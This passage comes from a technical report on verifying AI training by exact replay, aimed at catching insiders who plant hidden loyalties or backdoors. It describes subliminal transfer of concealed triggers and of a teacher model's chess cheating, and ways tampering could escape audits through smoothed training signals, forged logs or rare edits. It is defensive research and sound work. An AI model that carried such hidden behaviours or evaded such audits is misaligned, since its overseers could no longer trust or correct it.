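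Much of this overhead probably comes from making very different chips produce identical results. An auditor who uses the same GPUs as the original team only needs the arithmetic to repeat on that hardware, which seems to add far less overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's latest large models, also describes repeatable arithmetic for training with minimal loss of speed.

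OPEN-1B shows that complete replay can work for the pretraining of a small model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters and was trained on about 80 times as many tokens. Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary. An auditor who cannot inspect and rebuild it has to trust part of the original team's trainer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires access to the weights and the data, which a developer may refuse to give. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that it carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. This would help a company that builds on somebody else's base model. It is less useful to an auditor who already has full access, because replay takes much less computation than generating a proof.

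Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report needing two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself and covers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the original weights.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every training step of a large language model. In their system, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint before the auditor chooses some texts. The developer then proves how the checkpoint scores on those texts. This would stop a developer from exaggerating a model's abilities, but it is still a test of the finished model, and such tests are poor at detecting a secret loyalty when the auditor doesn't know what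 to look for.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype is about three years away. In the design, the trainer hashes intermediate results during the run, and separate devices record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks random values for the trainer to prove.

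The paper also lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so it excludes DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5. It also relies on sampling, so it can miss rare errors. Checking 4,605 random entries of a result is virtually certain to reveal an error that affects 1 percent of all entries, but has only about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing one that affects one entry in a million.

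### Where pretraining ends

These checks all assume that pretraining stops at a clear point, but current training pipelines often don't have one. DeepSeek began pretraining V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. It also added data about agent tasks during mid-training, a late phase that uses more carefully selected data. DeepSeek treats all of this as pretraining, but another company could save its base checkpoint before either change and count the rest as post-training.

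The difference matters because mid-training is attractive to an insider for many of the same reasons as post-training. The dataset is smaller and more carefully chosen, and it can contain examples of the model acting as an agent. If the auditor accepts the checkpoint from the end of mid-training, the re-run does not cover mid-training at all.

A model can also have several bases in succession. Cursor's Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor then pretrained further, so an auditor could reasonably treat either Kimi K2.5 or the further-pretrained checkpoint as the base. Even a model trained from scratch may inherit tampering from an earlier model's data. DeepSeek built V4's pretraining data on top of V3's, so any poisoned documents in the older dataset could have passed into the new one.

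### Teacher models are starting points too

Another complication is that much post-training data comes from other models, sometimes many of them. To post-train DeepSeek-V4, for example, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models, as it had for V3.2. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For tasks without a simple automatic check, the model being trained also scored the answers.

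DeepSeek then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teachers supply their own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = sum over teachers of (teacher's weight × KL(student, teacher))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The result depends on the weights of every teacher model and on the importance the team gave each teacher.

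If a company trained the teacher models it used for distillation from the same base checkpoint, the auditor can include their training in the re-run. A teacher from elsewhere is a second starting point. The auditor can hash its weights and repeat the distillation exactly, but neither step shows what the teacher had learned before.

Reading a teacher model's outputs may not reveal whether they will pass a trait to a student model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which a teacher told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference was passed on when both models came from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

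Dubiński and colleagues then tested a behavior closer to a hidden loyalty. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on 90,000 number sequences from the teacher, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The sequences contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. Training without the probabilities also worked but used 4.5 million sequences.

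In another experiment, a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess task passed the behavior on to students trained on numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model. Dubiński and colleagues mention secret loyalties as a reason for concern, but they did not test one.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also usually faded when the test prompts opened with different instructions from the training prompts. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

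Tang and colleagues also found transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, and the typical increase in its probability was 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. The risk therefore seems greatest when the teacher and student share a base, as DeepSeek-V4's do.

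Tang and colleagues also saw the effect in on-policy distillation. The student wrote all the training text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal, but the student still picked up the preference from the teacher's probabilities. An auditor reading the training text would find nothing written by the teacher to object to. However, these were simple preferences in very small models, and nobody has shown that a complicated loyalty would pass between frontier models in the same way.

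Screening the data by meaning may not stop the transfer either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a trait survived faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text. Other methods look for statistical traces, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites some success in picking out the affected part of a dataset. These methods might become a useful extra check, but for now, knowing how the teacher was trained is better protection. Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The teachers they studied held a preference about equally strongly but passed on different amounts of it, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed it.

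### A rule for placing the boundary

A re-run should start from the last independently hashed checkpoint saved before the original team began training on data it had written, selected for particular behaviours, or generated with another model. The re-run should repeat all training after that checkpoint, even if the company calls some of it pretraining. Any outside model that supplies text, scores or probabilities after that point needs its own hash, custody records and evidence of how it was trained.

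Under this rule, the boundary for Composer 2.5 is no later than Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5, so the re-run would include Cursor's continued pretraining. For DeepSeek-V4, the boundary is a checkpoint from before DeepSeek added the agent data, and the re-run would include training all the specialist teachers.

Sometimes nobody will have kept a suitable checkpoint, or the pretraining data will contain text from other models throughout. The auditor then has to start from a later checkpoint or accept models they cannot check, and should list any such checkpoint or model in the result as trusted without evidence.

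## Replaying the weight updates

Once the auditor has a base checkpoint, they can replay the logged updates. A single wrong bit makes two hashes differ, so most of the difficulty is getting the arithmetic to repeat exactly.

### Replaying a fine-tuning step

To replay a step of supervised fine-tuning, the auditor loads the training state from before the step and the batch of examples logged for that step. The auditor runs the model on the batch to get a probability for each token of the assistant's answers, and the loss is the average or sum of the negative log-probabilities. A backward pass then computes the gradient g for each weight.

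The optimizer turns the gradient into a change of the weights. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running values for every weight: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it works like this:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / √v

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and v are both 1, and the next gradient is −1. Then m falls to 0.8, v stays at 1, and AdamW lowers the weight by 0.8 times the learning rate. An auditor who had saved only the weights would have to restart m and v from zero. With AdamW's correction for fresh starts, the same gradient would then raise the weight by the full learning rate. Restarting from the weights alone can reverse the direction of a step, so the auditor needs the whole training state.

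DPO works the same way with labelled pairs, except that its loss also compares the policy with a frozen reference model. The auditor also needs that model's weights or its recorded log-probabilities.

### Replaying a reinforcement-learning step

By the time the trainer updates the policy, the rollouts and rewards are just numbers in a file. The auditor can replay the update as follows:

1. Read the rollouts as lists of tokens, with their recorded log-probabilities and rewards.
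2. Compute the advantages from the rewards, using the recipe's own rule.
3. Run the policy over the tokens to get the trainer's log-probabilities, and compute the ratio between the trainer's probability and the sampler's for each token.
4. Apply the recipe's limits on that ratio, combine the losses of all the tokens and compute the gradient.
5. Update the weights and the optimizer values, hash the new training state and compare the hash with the recorded one.

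Small details of the trainer can change the result. Trainers often discard some rollouts, such as groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. They pack rollouts of different lengths together to keep the GPUs busy, which affects the order in which numbers are added. They may also update the weights several times on the same rollouts, as Chang and colleagues did with each set of 4,096. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses which weights process each token. Some recipes have the trainer reuse the router's choices from sampling, in which case the log must also include those choices.

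### Why the order of additions matters

Gensyn had to fix the order of every sum for OPEN-1B because of rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be with three numbers in a common 16-bit format. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504, and neighbouring numbers near that size are 32 apart.

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

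In the second line, −65,503 rounds back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Differences in real training are usually far smaller, but they can build up because each step starts from the result of the one before. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The weights drifted further apart as training went on.

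### What the auditor has to keep the same

To get a bitwise match, the auditor has to set the random seed and control several other things. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, treats a seeded run and a bitwise-deterministic run as separate goals and describes the seeded kind as adding little overhead.

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Some fast kernels let many threads add to the same total as each one finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. Deterministic kernels add in a fixed order. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable reinforcement learning, includes instructions to uninstall FlashAttention 3, a fast attention kernel, and to keep the matrix-multiplication library's scratch memory fixed. A software update can replace a kernel without any change to the training code, so the auditor also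 needs the same library versions as the original run.

The GPUs also have to add up their gradients in a fixed order. vLLM's settings make them do this in a ring, passing partial sums from one GPU to the next. An auditor with fewer GPUs has to imitate the original grouping of these sums. The OPEN-1B audit program does this on a single device.

**Random numbers.** Some training methods randomly switch off parts of the model at each step, a technique called dropout. To repeat the same choices, the auditor has to restore the random number generator's state from the original run, but this can still fail on a different type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard generator gave inconsistent dropout values for long inputs despite identical seeds, so they wrote their own.

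Training on the same examples in a different order gives different weights, so the saved position in the data has to be exact. For OPEN-1B, that position included the partly filled window of text waiting for the next batch.

All this can slow training down, and some researchers decide against it. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. It used fixed seeds but left strict determinism off because the researchers estimated that training would take three to five times as long. Other teams have measured much smaller slowdowns on matching hardware.

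### ReplayAudit

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is the most complete test so far of replay for fine-tuning. In its setup, a client pays an outside company to fine-tune a model but doesn't trust the company to do the job as agreed. The company corresponds to the original team here, and the auditor may see the weights and the data.

The two sides first agree on the base model, data and settings, and hash them. After each training step, the company hashes a record of that step. The record contains hashes of the training state before and after the step, the batch, the reported loss, the learning rate and the size of the weight update. It also contains the hash of the previous record, which fixes the order of the records. The company saves the complete training state every few steps.

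When training ends, the company seals the run by handing over one hash that covers all the records. The auditor chooses steps at random only after that, because a company that knew the choice earlier could do just those steps honestly. The full design takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times, so that neither side can influence the choice. The version that Xia and colleagues tested used a local random-number generator instead.

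For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before that step, recomputes every step from there through the chosen one, and compares the states, losses and update sizes with the sealed records. Any missing record or mismatch, however small, leads to rejection.

Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps in this way: 900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. Every step matched bit for bit. They also checked whether deterministic training harmed the two smaller models, and found that accuracy at predicting held-out tokens stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

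Training did become slower, and more so with longer examples.

| Tokens per example | Slowdown at 1.5 billion parameters | Slowdown at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| 1,024 | 37.6% | 25.9% |
| 2,048 | 78.6% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of this came from the deterministic kernels. Hashing and record-keeping together added less than 1 percent. The trend is a concern for reinforcement learning, where a rollout can be a hundred times longer than the longest examples in the table. But the trend is probably due to the particular attention kernels used, since DeepSeek reports minimal loss of speed with kernels it wrote itself.

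They also tried a complete audit of a 100-step run on Qwen2.5-7B, after planting a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor randomly chose ten steps, including 35 and 51. The first seven passed. At step 35 the company had reported an update of size zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor stopped and rejected the run. Separate checks targeting steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults. The audit recomputed only 34 steps but took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training.

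All of these experiments used LoRA rather than full-parameter training, and Xia and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. With LoRA, a saved training state for the 7-billion-parameter model was only about 61 megabytes, so saving one every five steps was easy. A saved state from full-parameter training commonly needs at least 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer values, or 84 gigabytes for a model of that size and 12 terabytes for one with a trillion parameters. The auditor also needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the company.

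### The chance of hitting a bad step

If the auditor replays only a sample of steps, the chance of choosing at least one bad step is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

N is the number of steps in the run, k is the number of bad steps, and s is the number of steps the auditor samples. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no bad step.

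If an auditor randomly chooses 10 steps to check from a run of 200, and one step is bad, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. Xia and colleagues also give the number of checks needed for a 90 percent chance.

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that 10 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

Later steps don't make a bad step easier to find, because they can be correct calculations from the tampered weights.

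Starting from a checkpoint helps because an auditor who replays steps 11 to 14 to check step 14 will also detect a bad step at 12. If there are checkpoints every five steps and five bad steps in the middle of their blocks, the auditor can catch each bad step by choosing any of three steps to check, instead of only one. Ten random checks then have a 55 percent chance of exposing at least one bad step, compared with 22.8 percent if each check covers only the chosen step.

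These figures are good enough for a client who worries that a company will skip work, since skipping one step in 200 saves almost nothing. They are much less reassuring about an insider who edits the weights once, which is a reason to replay every step if the budget allows it.

### Choosing steps by their training signals

Another way to improve the odds is to check unusual-looking steps first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how far their change in loss and their update size departed from typical values. They labeled the top 15 percent suspicious, assigned about 80 percent of the checks to that group, and used the other checks on steps chosen at random from the remainder.

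They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, with three kinds of planted change. For each kind, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90 percent chance of choosing a bad step, then timed a complete audit of that size.

| Planted change | Bad steps among the 15 most suspicious | Checks needed, random / guided | Audit time in seconds, random / guided | Difference |
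|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 / 135 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 / 63 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 / 365 | +38% |

In the first row, 10 of the 12 guided checks go to the 15 suspicious steps. Two of those 15 steps are bad, and the 10 checks miss both 9.5 percent of the time. The remaining two checks lower the chance of missing every bad step to 8.5 percent.

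None of the skipped updates ranked high enough to be among the suspicious steps. The guided audit used its first 15 checks on honest steps and still needed another 31 on steps from the rest of the run.

The reduction in checks also depends on information that a real auditor doesn't have, because the researchers used the locations of the bad steps to set the number of checks. The company also reports the signals that guide the sampling. When Xia and colleagues replaced the signal values at the bad steps with smoother ones in a 200-step run, guided sampling needed 92 checks and random sampling needed 74. An insider planting a loyalty in the model would presumably make the training signals look ordinary, so guided checks seem most useful as an addition to a large random sample.

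Sampling may not save time in a run this short. Xia and colleagues also checked all 100 steps one by one, which took 766 seconds because the program kept returning to earlier checkpoints and replayed 395 steps in total. At that speed, a single pass from start to finish would check every step in about 195 seconds, less than the 265 seconds that 37 random checks took. Sampling saves time when the run is long and the chosen steps are far apart.

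### Earlier methods that allow a tolerance

ReplayAudit builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aims to let a model's owner prove that they trained it, for example after a theft. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the settings, the list of examples in each batch and signatures of the data. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and compares the results with the logged weights.

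Jia and colleagues let the verifier accept any result within a set distance of the logged one, because different hardware might prevent an exact match. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log would contain sudden jumps. ReplayAudit's use of update sizes comes from the same idea.

Several of the same researchers later found serious weaknesses. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues produced false logs that passed verification and took much less computation than real training. They trace part of the problem to the tolerance. Nobody knows precisely how hardware noise affects training, which a verifier would need to know to set the tolerance correctly. A tolerance wide enough to allow for that noise may also hide tampering. If the verifier uses a fixed rule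 to choose which updates to check, a forger can also influence the choice. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists robustness against forgers as an open problem.

An auditor inside the company has an easier task because they can use the same hardware and demand an exact match, with no tolerance. Early commitments guard against a log invented afterwards.

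*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) returns to allowing a tolerance so that checking takes less computation. In its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor checks each step right after the trainer finishes it. The auditor freezes the model's early layers, recomputes the update for only the last few, and measures the distance from the trainer's result. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on repeated honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

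This check was up to three times as fast as the training step. That is about the expected speedup, since the forward pass accounts for a third of the arithmetic and the auditor skips most of the backward pass. Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch. For most models, checking only the final layer showed a clear shift when 10 percent of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the shift was clear only when 50 percent was poisoned or the auditor checked a few more layers.

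This method has some appeal as a quick alarm during training. It is weaker evidence than an exact replay because the comparison does not cover changes confined to the early layers. Ten percent of a batch is also a lot of poisoned data. The method assumes identical hardware, so an auditor who could use it could probably do an exact replay instead. It does not suit LoRA, which does not change the final layer, and Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on reinforcement learning.

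### Replaying on different hardware

An auditor may not have the same GPUs as the original team, or may want to use different ones so that a fault or hidden change in one type of machine doesn't affect both runs. Software such as Gensyn's RepOps makes every chip add numbers in the same order, but is much slower. Two other approaches don't change the order.

Srivastava and colleagues have the original team do its calculations in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs are tiny at 64-bit precision, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between two possible values. For instance, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The original team therefore logs which way it rounded when a result was close to a midpoint, and the auditor rounds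 the same way.

This method produced identical weights on all three types of GPU, both for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The original run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times. An insider could try to influence the model through the logged rounding choices, but the auditor used only about 20 to 25 of them per step, which leaves little room for tampering.

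The log is a bigger problem. For GPT-2, it took up 18 to 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a reinforcement-learning batch of 4,096 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each would need about 1.5 terabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. AI chips are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that large models use. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

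Hawkeye puts all the extra work on the auditor, so the original team doesn't have to change anything about its training. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units to find out how they add and round. The units in the A100 generation add the running total and the first eight products, then add the other eight. Those in the H100 generation add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit of precision. The researchers wrote a program that imitates each type on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPU exactly in 100,000 random tests on small matrices. To use it, the auditor has to know which GPU the original team used.

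Hawkeye is too slow to replay a whole run. It took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which requires roughly 137 billion operations. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters takes about 192 billion operations per token, so at that speed the auditor would need more than a minute for every token. Hawkeye also covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced attention or a complete model. For now, it could help settle a dispute about a single calculation, but an auditor who wants to replay a whole run should get the same type of GPU as the original run used.

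### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

None of these studies replayed a full-parameter reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model, but some of their findings apply at any scale. The sampling formula relies only on counting, so it holds for any run with a fixed set of bad steps. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition in every model, and the auditor always needs the complete training state. The measured slowdowns and savings come from small LoRA runs and could be quite different elsewhere.

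There is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can repeat exactly, at least on a small scale. vLLM's guide includes a script that repeats a run bit for bit with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Hatta describes similar joint work by the developers of SGLang (another program for running language models) and slime (a training project). Both repeat the sampling as well as the updates, which should be harder than replaying from a log.

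Larger runs split one model across many GPUs, and how they split it affects the order in which numbers are added. OPEN-1B handled this for full-parameter pretraining on 48 GPUs. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents Unimatch, a system that keeps reinforcement learning bitwise consistent when the work is divided differently. If a machine fails and the others take over its share, the division of work can change from one step to the next, so the log has to include the layout at every step. In a mixture-of-experts model, even a difference in the last bit can make the router send a token to a different expert, after which the replay quickly diverges from the original run.

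Developers have their own reasons to solve these problems. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe a debugging system from the University of Michigan and ByteDance that compares training runs bit by bit. They point out that loss curves are too noisy to locate a fault, because one error gets lost among millions of operations. A company that already debugs this way would have much of what an auditor needs.

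Zhou and colleagues also report that hardware glitches can silently corrupt a calculation during a long run. An auditor's replay would then fail at that step even without tampering. The auditor can repeat the step on several machines to rule out a fault in their own equipment, then continue from the next saved state to see whether the rest of the run matches.

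## Checking the sampled rollouts

Replaying the weight updates doesn't check whether the policy really produced the logged rollouts, so the auditor has to check that separately. With ordinary software, rerunning the policy with the same prompt and random seed usually produces different text even when nobody has tampered with anything, so the auditor can't rely on an exact match.

### Why the same seed gives different text

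The inference engine, the program that generates rollouts, processes many requests together in a batch. It picks kernels that suit the batch, and different kernels can round differently, so a rollout's log-probabilities depend on which other requests the engine was handling at the time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, said in September 2025 that nearly all inference engines give inconsistent answers mainly because their load, and so their batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

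*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces several ways the batch affects the result. One common attention kernel splits a long sum into more or fewer pieces depending on the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, the engine chooses its settings from a table based on the number of tokens in the batch. When several GPUs share a model, the amount of data in the batch determines how they add up their results.

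Engines cache intermediate values for tokens they have already processed, which also affects how they group sums. If an engine reads a 100-token prompt in one go and then generates 50 tokens one at a time, it groups the sums differently than if it reads all 150 tokens at once. The grouping changes again if part of the prompt is already cached from an earlier request.

The number of GPUs that share the model also affects rounding, as it does in training. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) changed only this number for Qwen3-8B and found that its accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by more than 4 percent.

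These effects are common even without random sampling. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, always choosing the most likely token. With the engine's standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33.

A tiny numerical difference grows quickly as the model processes more tokens. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* changed a single number in the input for one token by the smallest rounding step. This changed the log-probabilities of later tokens by 69 to 91 percent as much as they differed between two ordinary engines that nobody had tried to match.

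When two tokens are nearly tied, such differences can change which one the seed selects, and the rest of the rollout then continues from different text. If each token had a 99.9 percent chance of coming out the same, a regenerated rollout of 1,000 tokens would match completely 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Three ways to check a rollout

An auditor can remove these differences, reproduce them, or allow for them.

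| Method | What the original team must do | What a match shows | Auditor's computing time, compared with generating the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate from the seed | Use a repeatable engine and log the seeds | This policy and this seed produce exactly this text | About the same |
| Replay the batch schedule | Log which requests shared each batch, and the kernels | The logged log-probabilities are exactly right | Slightly less |
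| Re-score the tokens in one pass | Log the tokens and their log-probabilities | The policy could plausibly have written this text | About a seventh, on the earlier estimate |

### Regenerating bit for bit

An engine is batch-invariant if it produces the same output bits for a request regardless of which other requests it processes at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this with kernels that compute each request's sums separately and in a fixed order. According to Willison, the code it released ran Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that this method caused a slowdown of 61.5 percent.

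LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang engine, built on those kernels and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent. It also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts, which it processes in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. Given two prompts of 6,000 tokens, SGLang would put the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second into one chunk, so where it cut the second prompt depended on the length of the first. In its deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed number of tokens.

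LMSYS then gave each request its own seed and connected SGLang to the training project slime. Two separate reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. At that time the method did not cover mixture-of-experts models or models split over more than two GPUs.

The training library verl has a similar mode. Its guide, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describes five layers, all of which have to be on:

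1. The trainer uses deterministic kernels and fixed seeds.
2. verl passes the same settings to every process before it starts.
3. The inference engine runs in batch-invariant mode, with a seed for each request.
4. Each request has a fixed priority, and a fixed rule decides which server handles it.
5. The reward model scores one response at a time, because its software has no batch-invariant mode.

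The first four layers typically reduce throughput by 10 to 30 percent, and the fifth can reduce it much further. Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging and research but not for production training. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and verl only prints a warning when a run uses one, so an auditor would need to read the warnings. The mode also doesn't work for rollouts that call tools, because tool run times vary, which changes the order in which requests reach the engine.

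### Repeatable runs and matching engines

SGLang and verl aim for repeatability, which means that running the whole process again gives the same rollouts and weights. Other projects aim for agreement between the engine that generates rollouts and the engine that trains on them, which means that both engines give exactly the same log-probability to the same token under the same weights.

A run can be repeatable even if its two engines disagree, because they can differ by the same amount every time. LMSYS's runs were already repeatable when it listed agreement between the engines as future work. Two engines can also agree on every token in a run that nobody can repeat because the seeds are missing.

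The auditor needs repeatability to regenerate rollouts. Agreement makes false entries in the log easy to spot, because the trainer's own calculation must then equal the logged log-probability exactly.

The first open demonstration that training and inference engines can be made to agree used a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers compared every kernel call in the two engines' forward passes and made them match. The run was 2.4 times slower than usual, and the two engines took turns on one machine, which is uncommon in large runs.

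*IsoExec* (Jiang) describes a more systematic approach for larger models. A written contract lists every choice that can affect rounding, and the two engines compare hashes of the contract before they run. Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way took 25 percent longer. An auditor could compare this hash with their own engine's to confirm that the numerical settings match.

### Detent and Unimatch

Two systems from November 2026 reduce the overhead much further. One is Detent, by Xin and colleagues. Many fast kernels already produce the same bits for a request in any batch, but the bits can differ when the system switches between kernels. Detent finds the few values that determine the choice of kernel, nine of them for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and fixes them before the run. It tunes these values to the expected workload so that the fixed choice is still fast.

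Xin and colleagues sampled 512 rollouts from each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B on four H100 GPUs. They regenerated the rollouts in different batches and with different caching, and every one matched the original bit for bit. Generation ran at 84 to 92 percent of the standard engine's speed, and at 87 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B for 100 steps, updating all its weights. With Detent, the trainer matched the log-probability of every token, and generation took 3 percent longer per token than with standard settings. Without Detent, the trainer matched between 1 and 48 percent of tokens, depending on the step.

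These guarantees hold only for one arrangement of GPUs, one engine version and one set of fixed values, so the auditor has to copy all of them. A common form of 8-bit arithmetic is also a problem, because it scales numbers by the largest value in the whole batch. Amazon's Rufus-Air team, among others, sampled mostly in 8-bit. Xin and colleagues plan to work on long agent rollouts next.

Unimatch, the system in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, makes the order of addition irrelevant. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so the GPUs have no subtotals to add. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the numbers to integers before adding them, and integers give the same total in any order. The trainer and the inference engine can therefore divide the model among GPUs in whatever way suits each.

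Over 300 training steps on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two engines matched on all 16.6 billion generated tokens, while unmodified engines differed on 88 percent of theirs. Across the two models tested, a step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual. The trainer's peak memory use was 21 to 34 percent higher.

Unimatch also prevented a collapse. With unmodified engines, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 percent to 2.2 percent by step 300. With Unimatch, it reached 36.7 percent. Reweighting each token in the loss to correct for the mismatch delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. A combination of several corrections avoided it but made each step take 35 to 47 percent longer. Each of these results comes from a single run.

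Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Detent prevented it. Developers may therefore adopt such systems to keep training stable, which would also help auditors. Developers won't always have this incentive, though, since Jiang found no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps.

Unimatch's guarantee covers log-probabilities but not gradients. Gradients in attention can depend on how the GPUs divide a long sequence, so replaying the weight updates still requires the original layout.

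Even with these systems, regenerating a rollout takes about as much computing time as generating it did. An auditor would normally regenerate a random sample, plus any rollouts that look suspicious. The original team also has to use a repeatable engine from the start, because nobody can add repeatability to a finished run.

### Replaying the batch schedule

If the original team used ordinary kernels, the auditor may still be able to get exact log-probabilities by rebuilding the original batches. Lu, Ni and Li (2026) did this in *SCALERLT* for Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Their engine postpones some of those passes and runs them together later, which saves time but groups the sums differently.

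Recomputing the log-probabilities one rollout at a time in 32-bit arithmetic gave values that were off by more than 0.00001 for about 18 percent of the tokens in 4,096-token rollouts. In 16-bit arithmetic, nearly every token was off by more than that.

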